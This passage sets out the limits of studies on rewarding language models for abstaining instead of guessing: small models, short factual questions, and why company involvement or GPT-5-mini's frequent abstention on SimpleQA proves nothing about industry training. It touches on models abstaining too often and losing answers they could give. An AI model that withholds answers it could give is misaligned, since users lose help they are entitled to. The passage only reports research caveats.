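The main experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters, mostly on short questions with a clear answer. Larger models may separate what they know from what they don't more reliably, and so would lose fewer answers, but these studies can't confirm that. Researchers from Meta and ByteDance took part in two of the studies, using openly available models, but this isn't evidence that either company trains its products this way. A model's behaviour alone also can't show whether other companies use such rewards. GPT-5-mini often abstains on SimpleQA, as a model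 trained with such a reward would, but preference data or fine-tuning examples that favour abstention could have the same effect.
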